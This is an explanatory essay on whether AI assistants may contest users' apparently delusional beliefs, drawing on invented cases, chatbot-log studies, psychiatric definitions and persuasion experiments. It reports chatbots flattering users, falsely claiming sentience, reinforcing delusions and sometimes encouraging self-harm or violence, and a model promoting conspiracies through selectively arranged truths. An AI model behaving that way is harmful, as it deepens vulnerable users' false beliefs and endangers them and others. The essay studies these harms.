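# When an AI assistant may try to change a user's beliefs against their wishes

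## The question and four cases to test it on

People use AI assistants, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for work, advice, company and talk about private troubles. Some users tell an assistant about a belief that looks like a delusion, meaning a belief that does not yield to contrary evidence and that the person's culture or community does not share (psychiatrists and philosophers dispute the definition). Sometimes the belief is an AI-associated delusion, which forms or grows during long use of a chatbot and which the press often calls "AI psychosis". Some of these users do not want anyone to question what they believe. May the assistant still argue with them, change the subject or end the conversation? When should it leave the belief alone?

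Four invented users make the question concrete. Each of them adds the same request: "please don't argue with me about this."

- In the neighbour case, a man believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. He wants help writing them a final warning.
- In the prophet case, a woman who is settled in a small church says that God speaks to her. She wants help planning a long fast.
- In the proof case, an amateur mathematician believes that he has proved a famous conjecture with the assistant's help. He plans to leave his job.
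- In the companion case, a woman believes that the assistant is conscious, that it loves her and that she must keep it secret from her family.

The neighbours might really be poisoning the man, and the assistant has no way to test his water. If he is wrong, the neighbours are in danger too. In the church case, the woman's congregation may well accept her belief, and a long fast is risky whether or not God asked for it. The proof case is the only one a competent stranger could settle, by checking the proof. In the companion case, the belief is about the assistant itself, and the secrecy cuts the woman off from the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

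### Three acts and four kinds of reply

"Arguing with a belief" covers three acts that may need different justifications. An assistant can decline to affirm the belief, disagree with it, or try to make the person give it up.

Declining to affirm a belief concerns only what the assistant itself says and does. The assistant doesn't have to judge the user's mind to do it, and ordinary honesty seems enough to justify it, because asking someone not to argue doesn't oblige them to pretend to agree. Disagreement goes further, because it tells the user something he has asked not to hear. Perhaps a single plain statement of disagreement is still fair, since he may otherwise take silence for agreement. Dislodging a belief means trying to change the user's mind against his stated wish, and it is the act that most needs a reason beyond the assistant being right.

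Most replies that bear on the user's belief are of four kinds. The examples are replies to the man in the neighbour case.

| Response | What the assistant does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm | Treats the belief as true, in words or by helping the user act on it | "They have done this to you for long enough, so here is a warning they'll take seriously." |
| Resist | States openly that it disagrees, and gives reasons | "I don't think your neighbours are poisoning you: nothing you've described points to poison, or to them." |
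| Redirect | Turns from whether the belief is true to the user's distress, his safety or people who could help | "You sound frightened and worn out; has a doctor seen you since this began?" |
| Refuse | Declines the task or topic, or ends the conversation | "I won't help write a warning to your neighbours." |

The replies do not correspond one-to-one with the acts. Redirecting and refusing both withhold affirmation without disagreeing. Resisting once is disagreement, but resisting in every message until the man gives in is an attempt to dislodge his belief. Redirecting can also be such an attempt if the assistant talks about doctors to covertly weaken the belief. An assistant can also do none of the four acts, for instance when it gives the man a soup recipe he asked for.

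Real replies mix these kinds of response. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model answer to a user who thinks that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. In it, ChatGPT first resists the belief ("No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts") and then redirects the user with breathing exercises and a suggestion to talk to a professional, a friend or a doctor.

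### What the chat logs of deluded users contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four fifths of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain and had a language model apply them to the whole collection. The model's labels agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of a sample of 560 judgements, so the rates are approximate.

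Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did.

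The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. When users voiced thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which they did in 69 messages, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%.

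Some of the study's logs resemble the invented cases. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Three users felt that someone was watching them. One tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet. But these users came forward because a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and the study has no ordinary users to compare them with. It describes what happens in conversations that have gone wrong, but can't be used to estimate how often conversations go wrong.

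### How a chatbot can feed a delusion

Sycophancy comes at least partly from training, because developers tune assistants on people's ratings of replies and people like agreement. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Anthropic's Claude assistant, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

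*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone could do the damage, even to a careful thinker. A simulated user starts undecided between a true hypothesis and a false one. In each round she states one of them, and the more she believes a hypothesis, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then draws two facts about the world and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or makes up, whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

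In the main simulations, each fact has a three in five chance of pointing to the truth, so every report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5. If misleading reports outnumber the others by twelve, she goes from even odds to over 99% confidence in the falsehood. This happened within 100 rounds in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, and almost never with an impartial one.

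Forbidding the chatbot to state falsehoods reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which facts to report. When the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot limited to the truth can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the view, which is 64% of the time. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly. The model leaves out friends, newspapers and every other source of evidence, so it shows that such a spiral is possible but not how common it is. The result still matters for what counts as affirming, because an assistant that answered the man's fears with a list of real cases of poisoning by neighbours would reinforce his belief without stating a single falsehood.

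In long conversations, a chatbot may also keep endorsing an idea because it has endorsed it before, a problem that sycophancy does not cover. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) went back to the 19 users' logs and estimated how much a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot raised the odds of another from either party, and how fast the effect faded. Users' delusional messages had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded by half within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this effect roughly tripled the odds that the next chatbot message would endorse a delusion, and it took two and a half turns to fade by half. This evidence rests on the timing of messages, because an experiment would be unethical,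 and a developing illness could explain some of the pattern.

Many assistants keep notes on a user and draw on them later, which can carry the problem from one conversation into the next. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in over-agreement, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with plain chat history across five models and finds more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase arises when the system extracts what to remember. This could happen if the system records "he thinks his neighbours are poisoning him" as "his neighbours are poisoning him", leaving out the doubts he voiced at the time.

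### How common it is

Nobody has a count of AI-associated delusions, only estimates from two companies' traffic and two sets of hospital records, each measuring something different. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in ChatGPT's users, while Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) summarises the study with the newest figures, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The news site PsyPost describes an earlier search of Danish psychiatric records.

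| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users active in a given week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues, 12–19 December 2025 | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Psychiatric News, December 2022 to April 2026 | Mental health patients at Vanderbilt whose psychosis clinicians' records link to chatbot use | 0.013% (28 of 215,712) |
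| PsyPost and Moore and colleagues, September 2022 to June 2025 | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region whom a chatbot may have harmed, in any way | 0.07% (38 of nearly 54,000) |

Three of the rates are close to 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure counts people, including users who would be ill even if chatbots did not exist. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, which would make OpenAI's figure about 560,000 people a week. An unknown share of these are false positives, which OpenAI accepts in order to catch rare cases. The Claude figure counts conversations, so one person can be counted many times, and it mostly measures the assistant's conduct. A conversation is rated severe if the assistant confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information, whatever the user's state. In 0.048% of conversations, users visibly adopted a distorted belief or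 acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, and the researchers regard this as a lower bound. Hospital records omit everyone who never reached a hospital or never mentioned a chatbot there, but they are based on a clinician's assessment.

The Vanderbilt study is small, but it bears directly on what an assistant can assume about a user. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of a group who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. In 64% of cases, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms; it rarely triggered new ones. The data come from a single site, and the researchers classified cases with a rating system that no one has clinically validated.

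In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Østergaard (2026) reports a case that looks more like a new onset. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, used ChatGPT intensively for eight weeks, at first for his master's thesis. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He wrote to politicians and was eventually admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he was well and in full-time work. Mania often first appears at about that age, so one case is not enough to establish whether the chatbot caused it. But both sources draw attention to users who have no diagnosis or psychiatrist and may have told only the assistant what they believe.

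### Three older disputes about changing adults' minds

People argued over interference with adults' beliefs long before chatbots. Three of those disputes left a record of arguments, rules and mistakes, and they separate considerations that the four cases mix together. Deprogrammers held religious converts against their will and pressed them to renounce their group, which raises the question of coercion. Exit counsellors talk about leaving with group members who are free to walk away, so their work depends on consent. Civil commitment, the detention of a person for psychiatric reasons without a criminal charge, requires courts and doctors to specify how ill or dangerous someone must be before others may override a refusal.

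An assistant differs from all of them in its powers. It cannot lock anyone up, and the user can close the window, so it may not need as strong a justification as a court does. But it talks to millions of people, so a rule that is wrong for one user in a thousand will be wrong for thousands of people. An assistant also usually has only what the user types, whereas a psychiatrist can examine a patient and telephone his sister. And it may end up arguing against a belief that its own earlier messages helped to form.

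## When a belief is a delusion and when it is only unusual

### The definition, clause by clause

Most discussions of delusion start from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The current edition, DSM-5-TR, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *I was trying to save the world* (2025), a paper on delusion-like ideas among Western Buddhist meditators, quotes this wording and notes that it could cover a wide range of beliefs, including religious beliefs and conspiracy theories.

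The glossary of DSM-5, the 2013 edition that DSM-5-TR revises, has a longer definition, which *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief that rests on incorrect inference and that the person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. It exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. Unlike the glossary, the shorter description doesn't require a delusion to be false. It mentions culture only to explain which delusions count as "bizarre": those that are clearly implausible and that peers from the same culture cannot understand.

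Fixity does not distinguish delusions from many other beliefs. People hold political opinions very rigidly, and some studies suggest that patients have no more conviction in their delusions than other people have in religious or idiosyncratic beliefs. Fixity also takes time to observe, because someone has to offer contrary evidence and see whether the belief changes. The four users have asked the assistant not to do this. Their request is poor evidence that their beliefs are fixed, since healthy people also ask others not to argue with them about their faith, politics or divorce.

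The clause about conflicting evidence assumes that such evidence exists and that the person has seen it. For some delusions, no such evidence can exist. No observation could show the woman in the prophet case that God doesn't speak to her. Other delusions turn out to be true. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives the example of someone who firmly believes that the authorities are watching him, finds proof in every trivial event, and happens to be under surveillance. Many psychiatrists would still call his belief a delusion because of how he reached it. If they are right, checking the facts can't settle whether a person is deluded, although it can show whether he needs help with a real problem.

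The exemption for shared beliefs is sensible because it stops psychiatrists from diagnosing whole religions and reflects a real difference in what beliefs do for people. The Conversation's *Is belief in God a delusion?* explains that shared beliefs mark people as members of a group and help them gain trust and cooperation, while psychiatrists usually see delusions as idiosyncratic. Holding a belief that nobody else shares tends to isolate a person.

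But the exemption protects large groups better than lone believers. Two people can hold the same belief for the same bad reasons, and only the one whose community doesn't share it counts as deluded. The founder of a religion has no fellow believers at first, so the exemption doesn't apply. Critics add that the clause rules out group delusions by definition and doesn't explain why the number of believers should matter. Shared beliefs seem less strange partly because they are familiar, as a murder trial in Utah illustrates. In 1984 Ron Lafferty and his brother Dan, both Mormon fundamentalists, killed their sister-in-law and her baby and claimed that Jesus had told them to. Noel Gardner, a psychiatrist who testified that Ron's beliefs were not pathological, pointed out that many Christians believe that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, an idea that would sound very strange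 to anyone who had not grown up with it.

It is also unclear which group counts. *Culture, salience, and psychiatric diagnosis* advises clinicians to look for the context in which a belief makes sense rather than judge it by their own norms. Online, almost anyone can find such a context, perhaps a forum with a few hundred members. A chatbot that agrees with everything may give the user the same feeling of company, but it is not a community, so its agreement should not count towards the exemption.

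### Religious believers who score like patients

Several studies have compared believers with psychiatric patients. In *Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations*, Peters, Day and colleagues (1999) gave two delusion questionnaires to four groups: Hare Krishnas and Druids, Christians, non-religious people, and psychotic in-patients with delusions. One was the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory, which lists unusual beliefs and asks how distressing, preoccupying and convincing the person finds each one. The Hare Krishnas and Druids endorsed about as many items as the patients and held those beliefs with as much conviction. But they were significantly less distressed and preoccupied than the patients, and no more distressed than the Christians and non-religious people. The Christians and non-religious people didn't differ on any of the delusion measures, so being religious did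 not by itself raise the scores.

High scores also occur outside new religious movements. Researchers gave the same inventory to patients of general practitioners in south-western France. Among those who had never had psychiatric treatment, 46.9% reported telepathic communication and 25.5% reported that someone was persecuting them.

Hearing voices follows a similar pattern. In *Affective reactions to auditory hallucinations in psychotic, evangelical and control groups*, Davies, Griffin and Vice (2001) asked people whether they had ever heard a voice when nobody was there. Those who said yes rated how it made them feel on eight-point scales.

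| Group | Number of people | Had heard a voice | Average feeling (higher is more positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither evangelical nor treated for mental illness | 55 | 27% | 5.72 |
| Evangelical Christians | 29 | 59% | 6.78 |
| People with schizophrenia, in remission | 18 | 100% | 4.88 |

The evangelicals heard voices more often than the ordinary comparison group and enjoyed them more. The people with schizophrenia were in remission, and patients in the middle of an episode would probably have given lower ratings.

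Similar ideas trouble some people much less than others, and one study suggests that good relationships and quality of life are part of what protects them. *Social relationships and quality of life moderate distress associated with delusional ideation* (Lim, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) compared 29 members of a new religious movement with 25 people who had psychotic disorders and 63 controls. *Clinical profiles of Hare Krishna devotees* reports psychological tests on all 42 members of a temple in Melbourne. Their scores were within the normal range, as were the results of psychiatric interviews with six members chosen at random.

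These samples are small, and they miss anyone who left a movement because the belief had become unbearable. A Hare Krishna who ticks an item about having a special mission may be reporting doctrine. The scores can also be read less favorably, since *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples* suggests that preoccupation and membership of a less mainstream religion may be signs of more pathological belief. Still, if content and conviction don't distinguish a Druid from an in-patient on a questionnaire, an assistant can't expect to use them to tell the two apart in a chat.

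Distress is a better test, but it isn't a safe one. A later German study also found that distress was the main difference between patients' delusions and similar beliefs in other people, though unlike Peters and colleagues it did not find a difference in preoccupation. But someone with mania can feel elated while spending all his savings, and a sane person with a real stalker is very distressed.

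### Overvalued ideas

Psychiatrists call some passionate convictions overvalued ideas and distinguish them from delusions. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, which is about violent extremists, describes an overvalued idea as a rigid, preoccupying belief that others in the person's culture or subculture share and that the person defends and amplifies. A delusion is fixed, false and idiosyncratic. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, whose 1913 work still shapes the field, thought that overvalued ideas grow out of someone's personality and delusions out of an illness.

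American manuals use the term "overvalued idea" differently, to mean an unreasonable belief that the person can still admit might be wrong. By this definition, it differs from a delusion in how firmly the person holds it, not in whether others share it. Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?*, a guide for practitioners, warns that the two can be hard to tell apart.

The trial of Anders Breivik shows how hard it is to tell a delusion from an unusual belief. In 2011 Breivik killed 77 people in Norway and said that he belonged to a secret order of knights defending Europe against Islam and feminism. One pair of court-appointed psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. A second pair found that he was not psychotic, and the court agreed. All four had interviewed him at length, which an assistant can't do. He was equally dangerous whichever pair was right, so an assistant that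 checks only for delusions will overlook some of the most dangerous users.

### What philosophers think delusions are

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti holds that delusions are beliefs, and irrational in much the same way as many ordinary beliefs. People without any illness also ignore evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they say they believe, so these failings don't show that delusions are a different kind of mental state. Population surveys offer some support for this view. The Netherlands Mental Health Survey and Incidence Study classified 3.3% of about 7,000 people as having delusions and another 8.7% as having similar ideas that didn't distress them. Research on paranoia has also found a smooth gradient from common suspicions to rare and severe ones, with no gap where illness begins.

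Followers of Jaspers object that such surveys record what people believe but not what holding the belief is like. They hold that even a patient and sympathetic clinician can't understand how a true delusion arose from the person's life and character. The person may feel unexplained tension for days, during which everything seems to have changed, before the delusion comes as a sudden revelation. But religious conversions can also be sudden, and researchers who interviewed people in detail about their spiritual experiences could not distinguish these from psychotic ones by form or content.

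Other philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs. Consider a man with Capgras delusion, who says that an impostor has replaced his wife. He may go on living with the supposed impostor and make no effort to find his real wife. Since beliefs normally respond to evidence and guide action, Gregory Currie proposes that such a man imagines the replacement and mistakes his imagining for a belief. Andy Egan places delusions somewhere between imagining and believing. The dispute is about how closely a state must track evidence and guide behaviour to count as a belief. If Currie is right, arguing with the man about the evidence addresses a belief he does not hold. However, the man in the neighbour case is about to write to the people he suspects, so his state guides his actions whether or not it is a belief.

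A third view distinguishes delusions by harm or loss of function. One definition quoted in Bortolotti's *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* (2015) counts people as deluded only if they hold a conviction that the evidence does not warrant and that also "jeopardises their day-to-day functioning". By this definition, the contented Druid is not deluded. But harm depends partly on how other people react, and a village that shuns a heretic can ruin his life without making him ill. Functioning is also a poor guide to whether a belief is true, since whistleblowers often lose their jobs, sleep and friends over something accurate. Still, this view is useful to an assistant because it can rarely find out whether a belief is a delusion, but users often mention that they have stopped sleeping or are about to resign.

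### Epistemic innocence

Bortolotti has also argued that some irrational beliefs do their holders good as thinkers. She calls a belief "epistemically innocent" if it meets two conditions:

- Adopting, keeping or reporting the belief gives the person a significant epistemic benefit, meaning that it helps her to gain or keep knowledge, understanding or the ability to reason.
- A less irrational belief is not available to her or would not bring the same benefit.

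A delusion might explain a terrifying experience and ease someone's anxiety enough that she can think about other things. A better belief may be unavailable to her because she can't form it, because it is too distressing to accept, or because it seems too alien to take seriously as an explanation.

In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Uwe Peters (2026) applies this test of innocence to people who say that a chatbot is conscious. He distinguishes ten attitudes that the same sentence can express. They include a company's pretence for marketing, play-acting, a precautionary policy of treating chatbots as conscious, an honest belief that contrary evidence would change, a biased belief and a bizarre delusion. Most of these involve no illness. The test matters for the biased and delusional beliefs, and its result depends on who holds them.

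Someone who knows little about AI and believes a chatbot is conscious can pass the test. The chatbot talks like a person, she normally takes talking as a sign of a mind, and an expert's denial may make no sense to her. The belief lets her use the system with confidence and curiosity. A lonely, bereaved or mentally ill user can also pass, even if the belief is a delusion, when talking to what feels like an understanding listener helps her hold on to her memories and her sense of who she is, and losing that listener would harm her too much. A user who simply finds a chatbot more convenient than people fails, because he could easily believe otherwise. A developer who knows how the system works and profits from thinking it conscious also fails. In Uwe Peters's account, someone who fails the test is to blame only if they also neglected a duty to seek or weigh evidence and had no excuse.

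He grants that the treatment of inexperienced users may look lenient, and that the harms of a delusion may vastly outweigh its benefits. He also advises referring deluded users to mental health professionals. So innocence is a reason not to blame someone, and perhaps to be careful about what a correction would take away, but it does not mean that an assistant should leave the belief alone. The second condition also depends partly on the assistant. Uwe Peters observes that the more a company designs a chatbot to seem conscious, the less available the accurate belief is to users, and the greater the company's responsibility. An assistant that says plainly what it is makes the accurate belief easier to reach without having to argue for it.

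### Political abuse and true reports

People have long misused psychiatric labels against those whose ideas they found inconvenient. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that a disease he called "drapetomania" made enslaved people run away. In the twentieth century, some American families hired deprogrammers to try to change political activists and, in one case, a lesbian woman.

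The best-known case is from the Soviet Union, where the Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his school described a "sluggish schizophrenia" that progressed so slowly that the patient might never have hallucinations or other obvious signs of psychosis. Its supposed symptoms included stubbornness, conflict with authority and "reformist delusions", the belief that society needed to change. The category was loose enough that the state could use it to send dissidents to psychiatric hospitals without hearing their arguments in open court.

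In 1969 psychiatrists in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general who campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, and found him sane. The Serbsky Institute in Moscow then overruled them and diagnosed him with paranoid personality development, citing his reformist ideas. He spent years in psychiatric detention. American psychiatrists who examined him in 1979 found no sign of mental illness, past or present.

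Some of the doctors knew they were misdiagnosing dissidents, but perhaps not all did. The American psychiatrist Walter Reich interviewed Soviet colleagues and concluded that many of them sincerely believed the diagnosis. Open dissent was so rare and dangerous in their society that a dissident really did seem strange to them. The possibility of sincere error is more relevant to AI assistants than the deliberate abuse is. A company that doesn't want to silence anyone may still train an assistant to treat opinions as symptoms just because they are rare.

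Mistakes of this kind also happen to individuals. Martha Mitchell was the wife of John Mitchell, who ran President Nixon's re-election campaign in 1972. After burglars working for the campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, she told reporters that the White House was involved in illegal activity. She also said that a guard had held her in a California hotel room and that someone had forcibly sedated her there. Nixon's aides said that she drank and was unstable. In 1975 James McCord, one of the convicted burglars, confirmed that she had told the truth about what happened to her. The psychologist Brendan Maher later coined the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases in which a clinician mistakes a true but improbable report for a delusion.

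Clinicians make this mistake because they usually judge a story by how likely it sounds, and few investigate it. Many things that paranoid patients fear, such as surveillance, stalking and poisoning, do happen to some people. An assistant can ask what the person has seen and whether anyone else has seen it, but it cannot verify the answers.

### Epistemic injustice and the clinicians' reply

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a listener gives someone's word less credit than it deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person speaking. Other philosophers and some psychiatrists argue that people with psychiatric diagnoses suffer it constantly. Once a patient has a diagnosis of schizophrenia, staff may doubt what he reports about an assault, a side effect or a pain in his chest, although the diagnosis gives them little reason to. He also has trouble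 convincing them that they are wrong, because protest can look like another symptom.

This wrongs him partly because the assault goes uninvestigated and partly because other people stop treating him as someone they can learn anything from. An assistant could do the same to a user who once mentioned a diagnosis, particularly if it stores the diagnosis and uses it to interpret every later message.

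Clinicians answer that doubting a patient is not always prejudice. Psychosis impairs judgement about particular subjects, and a doctor who fully believed a persecutory delusion would also be making an error. Brent Kious, an American psychiatrist, and two colleagues argued in 2023 that most charges of epistemic injustice against psychiatry are unfounded, that good clinical practice already requires doctors to listen and to check, and that changing practice in response could harm patients. Missing a real illness also wrongs people. If everyone around someone accepts his point of view and his first psychotic episode goes unrecognised, he may lose months in which treatment could have helped, as well as his job or his marriage.

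Both sides can accept that credibility should vary with the subject. A man who is deluded about his neighbours may be reliable about his medication, his rent and how badly he slept, so doubting him on the first subject doesn't justify an assistant in doubting him on the others. The sides differ on how often clinicians misjudge credibility, and the philosophical argument can't settle that. An assistant knows much less about the person than a clinician does, so it has less excuse for a confident diagnosis. It can usually treat him fairly by discussing his claim and his plans without judging his state of mind.

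### The four cases under the definitions

The neighbour case has the most common delusional theme. A pooled analysis of 102 studies from around the world found persecutory delusions in 64.5% of patients. But the definition helps the assistant very little here. Nobody outside the dispute shares the man's belief about his neighbours, but that would also be true if they were guilty, so its idiosyncrasy isn't evidence that it is a delusion. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, discuss a user who writes that a drug cartel is after him. They point out that a language model can't get the facts it would need to check this from his message, and that it also lacks the non-verbal cues therapists rely on. In the neighbour case, the man's reasons for his belief may help the assistant a little more. A laboratory report on his tap water would be stronger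 evidence than a neighbour's cough that he takes for a signal. Whether or not he is right, the warning letter could lead to a fight or a court case against him.

Under the definition, the woman's belief in the prophet case is probably not a delusion. Iyassu, Jolley and colleagues, who studied religious delusions in psychosis, count a belief as a delusion only if it is idiosyncratic. They exclude beliefs shared by an existing religious group, even when the believer has a psychotic illness. If the woman's church teaches that God speaks to its members, her belief is at most unusual. But the exclusion covers only beliefs the church shares. A congregation that accepts divine guidance might still be alarmed to hear that God had told her alone to stop drinking water. Her fellow members can judge whether a belief fits their church's teaching much better than an assistant can.

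A change in her life would also be informative. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* summarises the view of the psychiatrist Andrew Sims, who looks for other psychotic symptoms and asks whether the person's behaviour and goals after a religious experience resemble the course of an illness or a life enriched by the experience. None of this makes a long fast safe, and the assistant can say so without giving an opinion on God.

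A few years ago, the claim in the proof case would have been strong evidence that the man was delusional. Grandiose delusions often involve a special talent or discovery, and amateurs who announced proofs of famous conjectures were almost always wrong. In 2026, however, AI-assisted proofs settled several famous open problems. An amateur's proof is still much more likely to be wrong than right, but "I proved it with an AI" is no longer a bizarre belief, and it is weaker evidence of illness than it used to be.

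Someone can also test his claim without judging the man. The assistant can offer to write the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the proof has a gap, the checker will reject that step. He or an expert must still confirm that the formal statement really is the conjecture, because an assistant that tends to please users might prove something easier. His reaction to a failed check would be better evidence of whether his belief is fixed than anything he has written so far. A successful check would not show that he was well, since a person can be both ill and right, and it would not make leaving his job a good idea.

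The beliefs in the companion case differ in how well they fit the definitions of a delusion. The belief that a chatbot is conscious is hardly unusual. Uwe Peters cites surveys in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT, although most experts see little or no evidence for it. The user's belief that the assistant loves her is closer to a recognised delusion, in which someone is convinced that a stranger is secretly in love with them. Peters suggests that her belief may qualify as a delusion if she holds to it against the evidence and it damages her life.

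*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) places such cases in a long series that includes patients who believed the radio, and later the television, was sending them personal messages. The paper identifies the interactivity of chatbots as the important change, and this interactivity complicates the diagnosis as well as the risk. A viewer who believed that a newsreader loved her had not been told so, but the assistant may have told this woman that it loved her. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs also often claimed to be sentient. If she believes the assistant loves her because it said so, her inference may be no stranger than that of someone who believes a letter.

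Her belief that she must keep the relationship secret from her family has no such ordinary explanation, unless the assistant suggested that too. Secrecy also prevents her family from questioning her other beliefs, and her response to their doubts would help show whether those beliefs can change.

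## Paternalism, persuasion and manipulation

### An argument for changing the user's mind

Suppose the man's belief about his neighbours really is a delusion. An assistant still needs a reason to try to dislodge it, because he has asked it not to argue. The case for trying anyway rests on five premises:

1. The belief is false.
2. Holding it harms the user.
3. The user cannot correct it alone.
4. The assistant can correct it.
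5. The harm outweighs the wrong of interfering.

All five have to hold for the same user, and each of the four cases has trouble with at least one.

The assistant can readily test only the belief in the proof case, and even when a belief is false, that alone does little to justify trying to change it against the user's wishes. People hold false beliefs about their ancestry, their diets and their luck, and few would want an assistant to keep arguing with them about these after they had asked it to stop.

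The premise about harm doesn't separate the harm a belief does from the harm a plan does. The fast threatens the woman's health, but hearing from God may be one of the better things in her life. The amateur mathematician will lose his income by resigning, not by thinking well of his proof. An assistant that can object to a plan, or decline to help with it, has less reason to try to change the belief behind it. The premise is stronger when the belief itself does harm. A man who lies awake listening for poisoners will still lie awake if he never sends his letter. Removing a belief can also do harm, as when the woman in the companion case might lose the only listener she thinks she has.

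Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gives a general reason to think people can't correct themselves. They overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should take advice but not why they should. If so, a user's refusal to hear arguments is weak evidence that he doesn't need them. But overconfidence is nearly universal, including among the people who train assistants, so it can't show which users' wishes an assistant may override. A user who can't correct his belief alone might still do so with help from his sister or doctor, which is a reason to involve them rather than let the assistant argue.

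### What open argument can do

Experiments bear most directly on the premise that the assistant can correct the belief. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a short text conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still down two months later, which challenged psychologists' long-held doubt that facts could move committed believers in conspiracy theories. In a 2025 follow-up by Boissin and colleagues, belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so deference to a machine doesn't seem to explain the result.

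*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what does explain it by running the conversation with 1,290 people in eight versions, most of which removed one possible cause. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Six of the versions are most relevant here.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
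| The AI has instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The researchers tell participants that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so it could have missed smaller differences. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat.

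This suggests that an assistant can announce its aim and still persuade almost as well. It also needn't wear anyone down, because one message produces most of the effect. But the conversations mostly made participants less confident in the belief rather than leading them to abandon it. Of the participants who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

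The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed at about 11. Some of the remaining increase came from true statements that the model selected or arranged in misleading ways.

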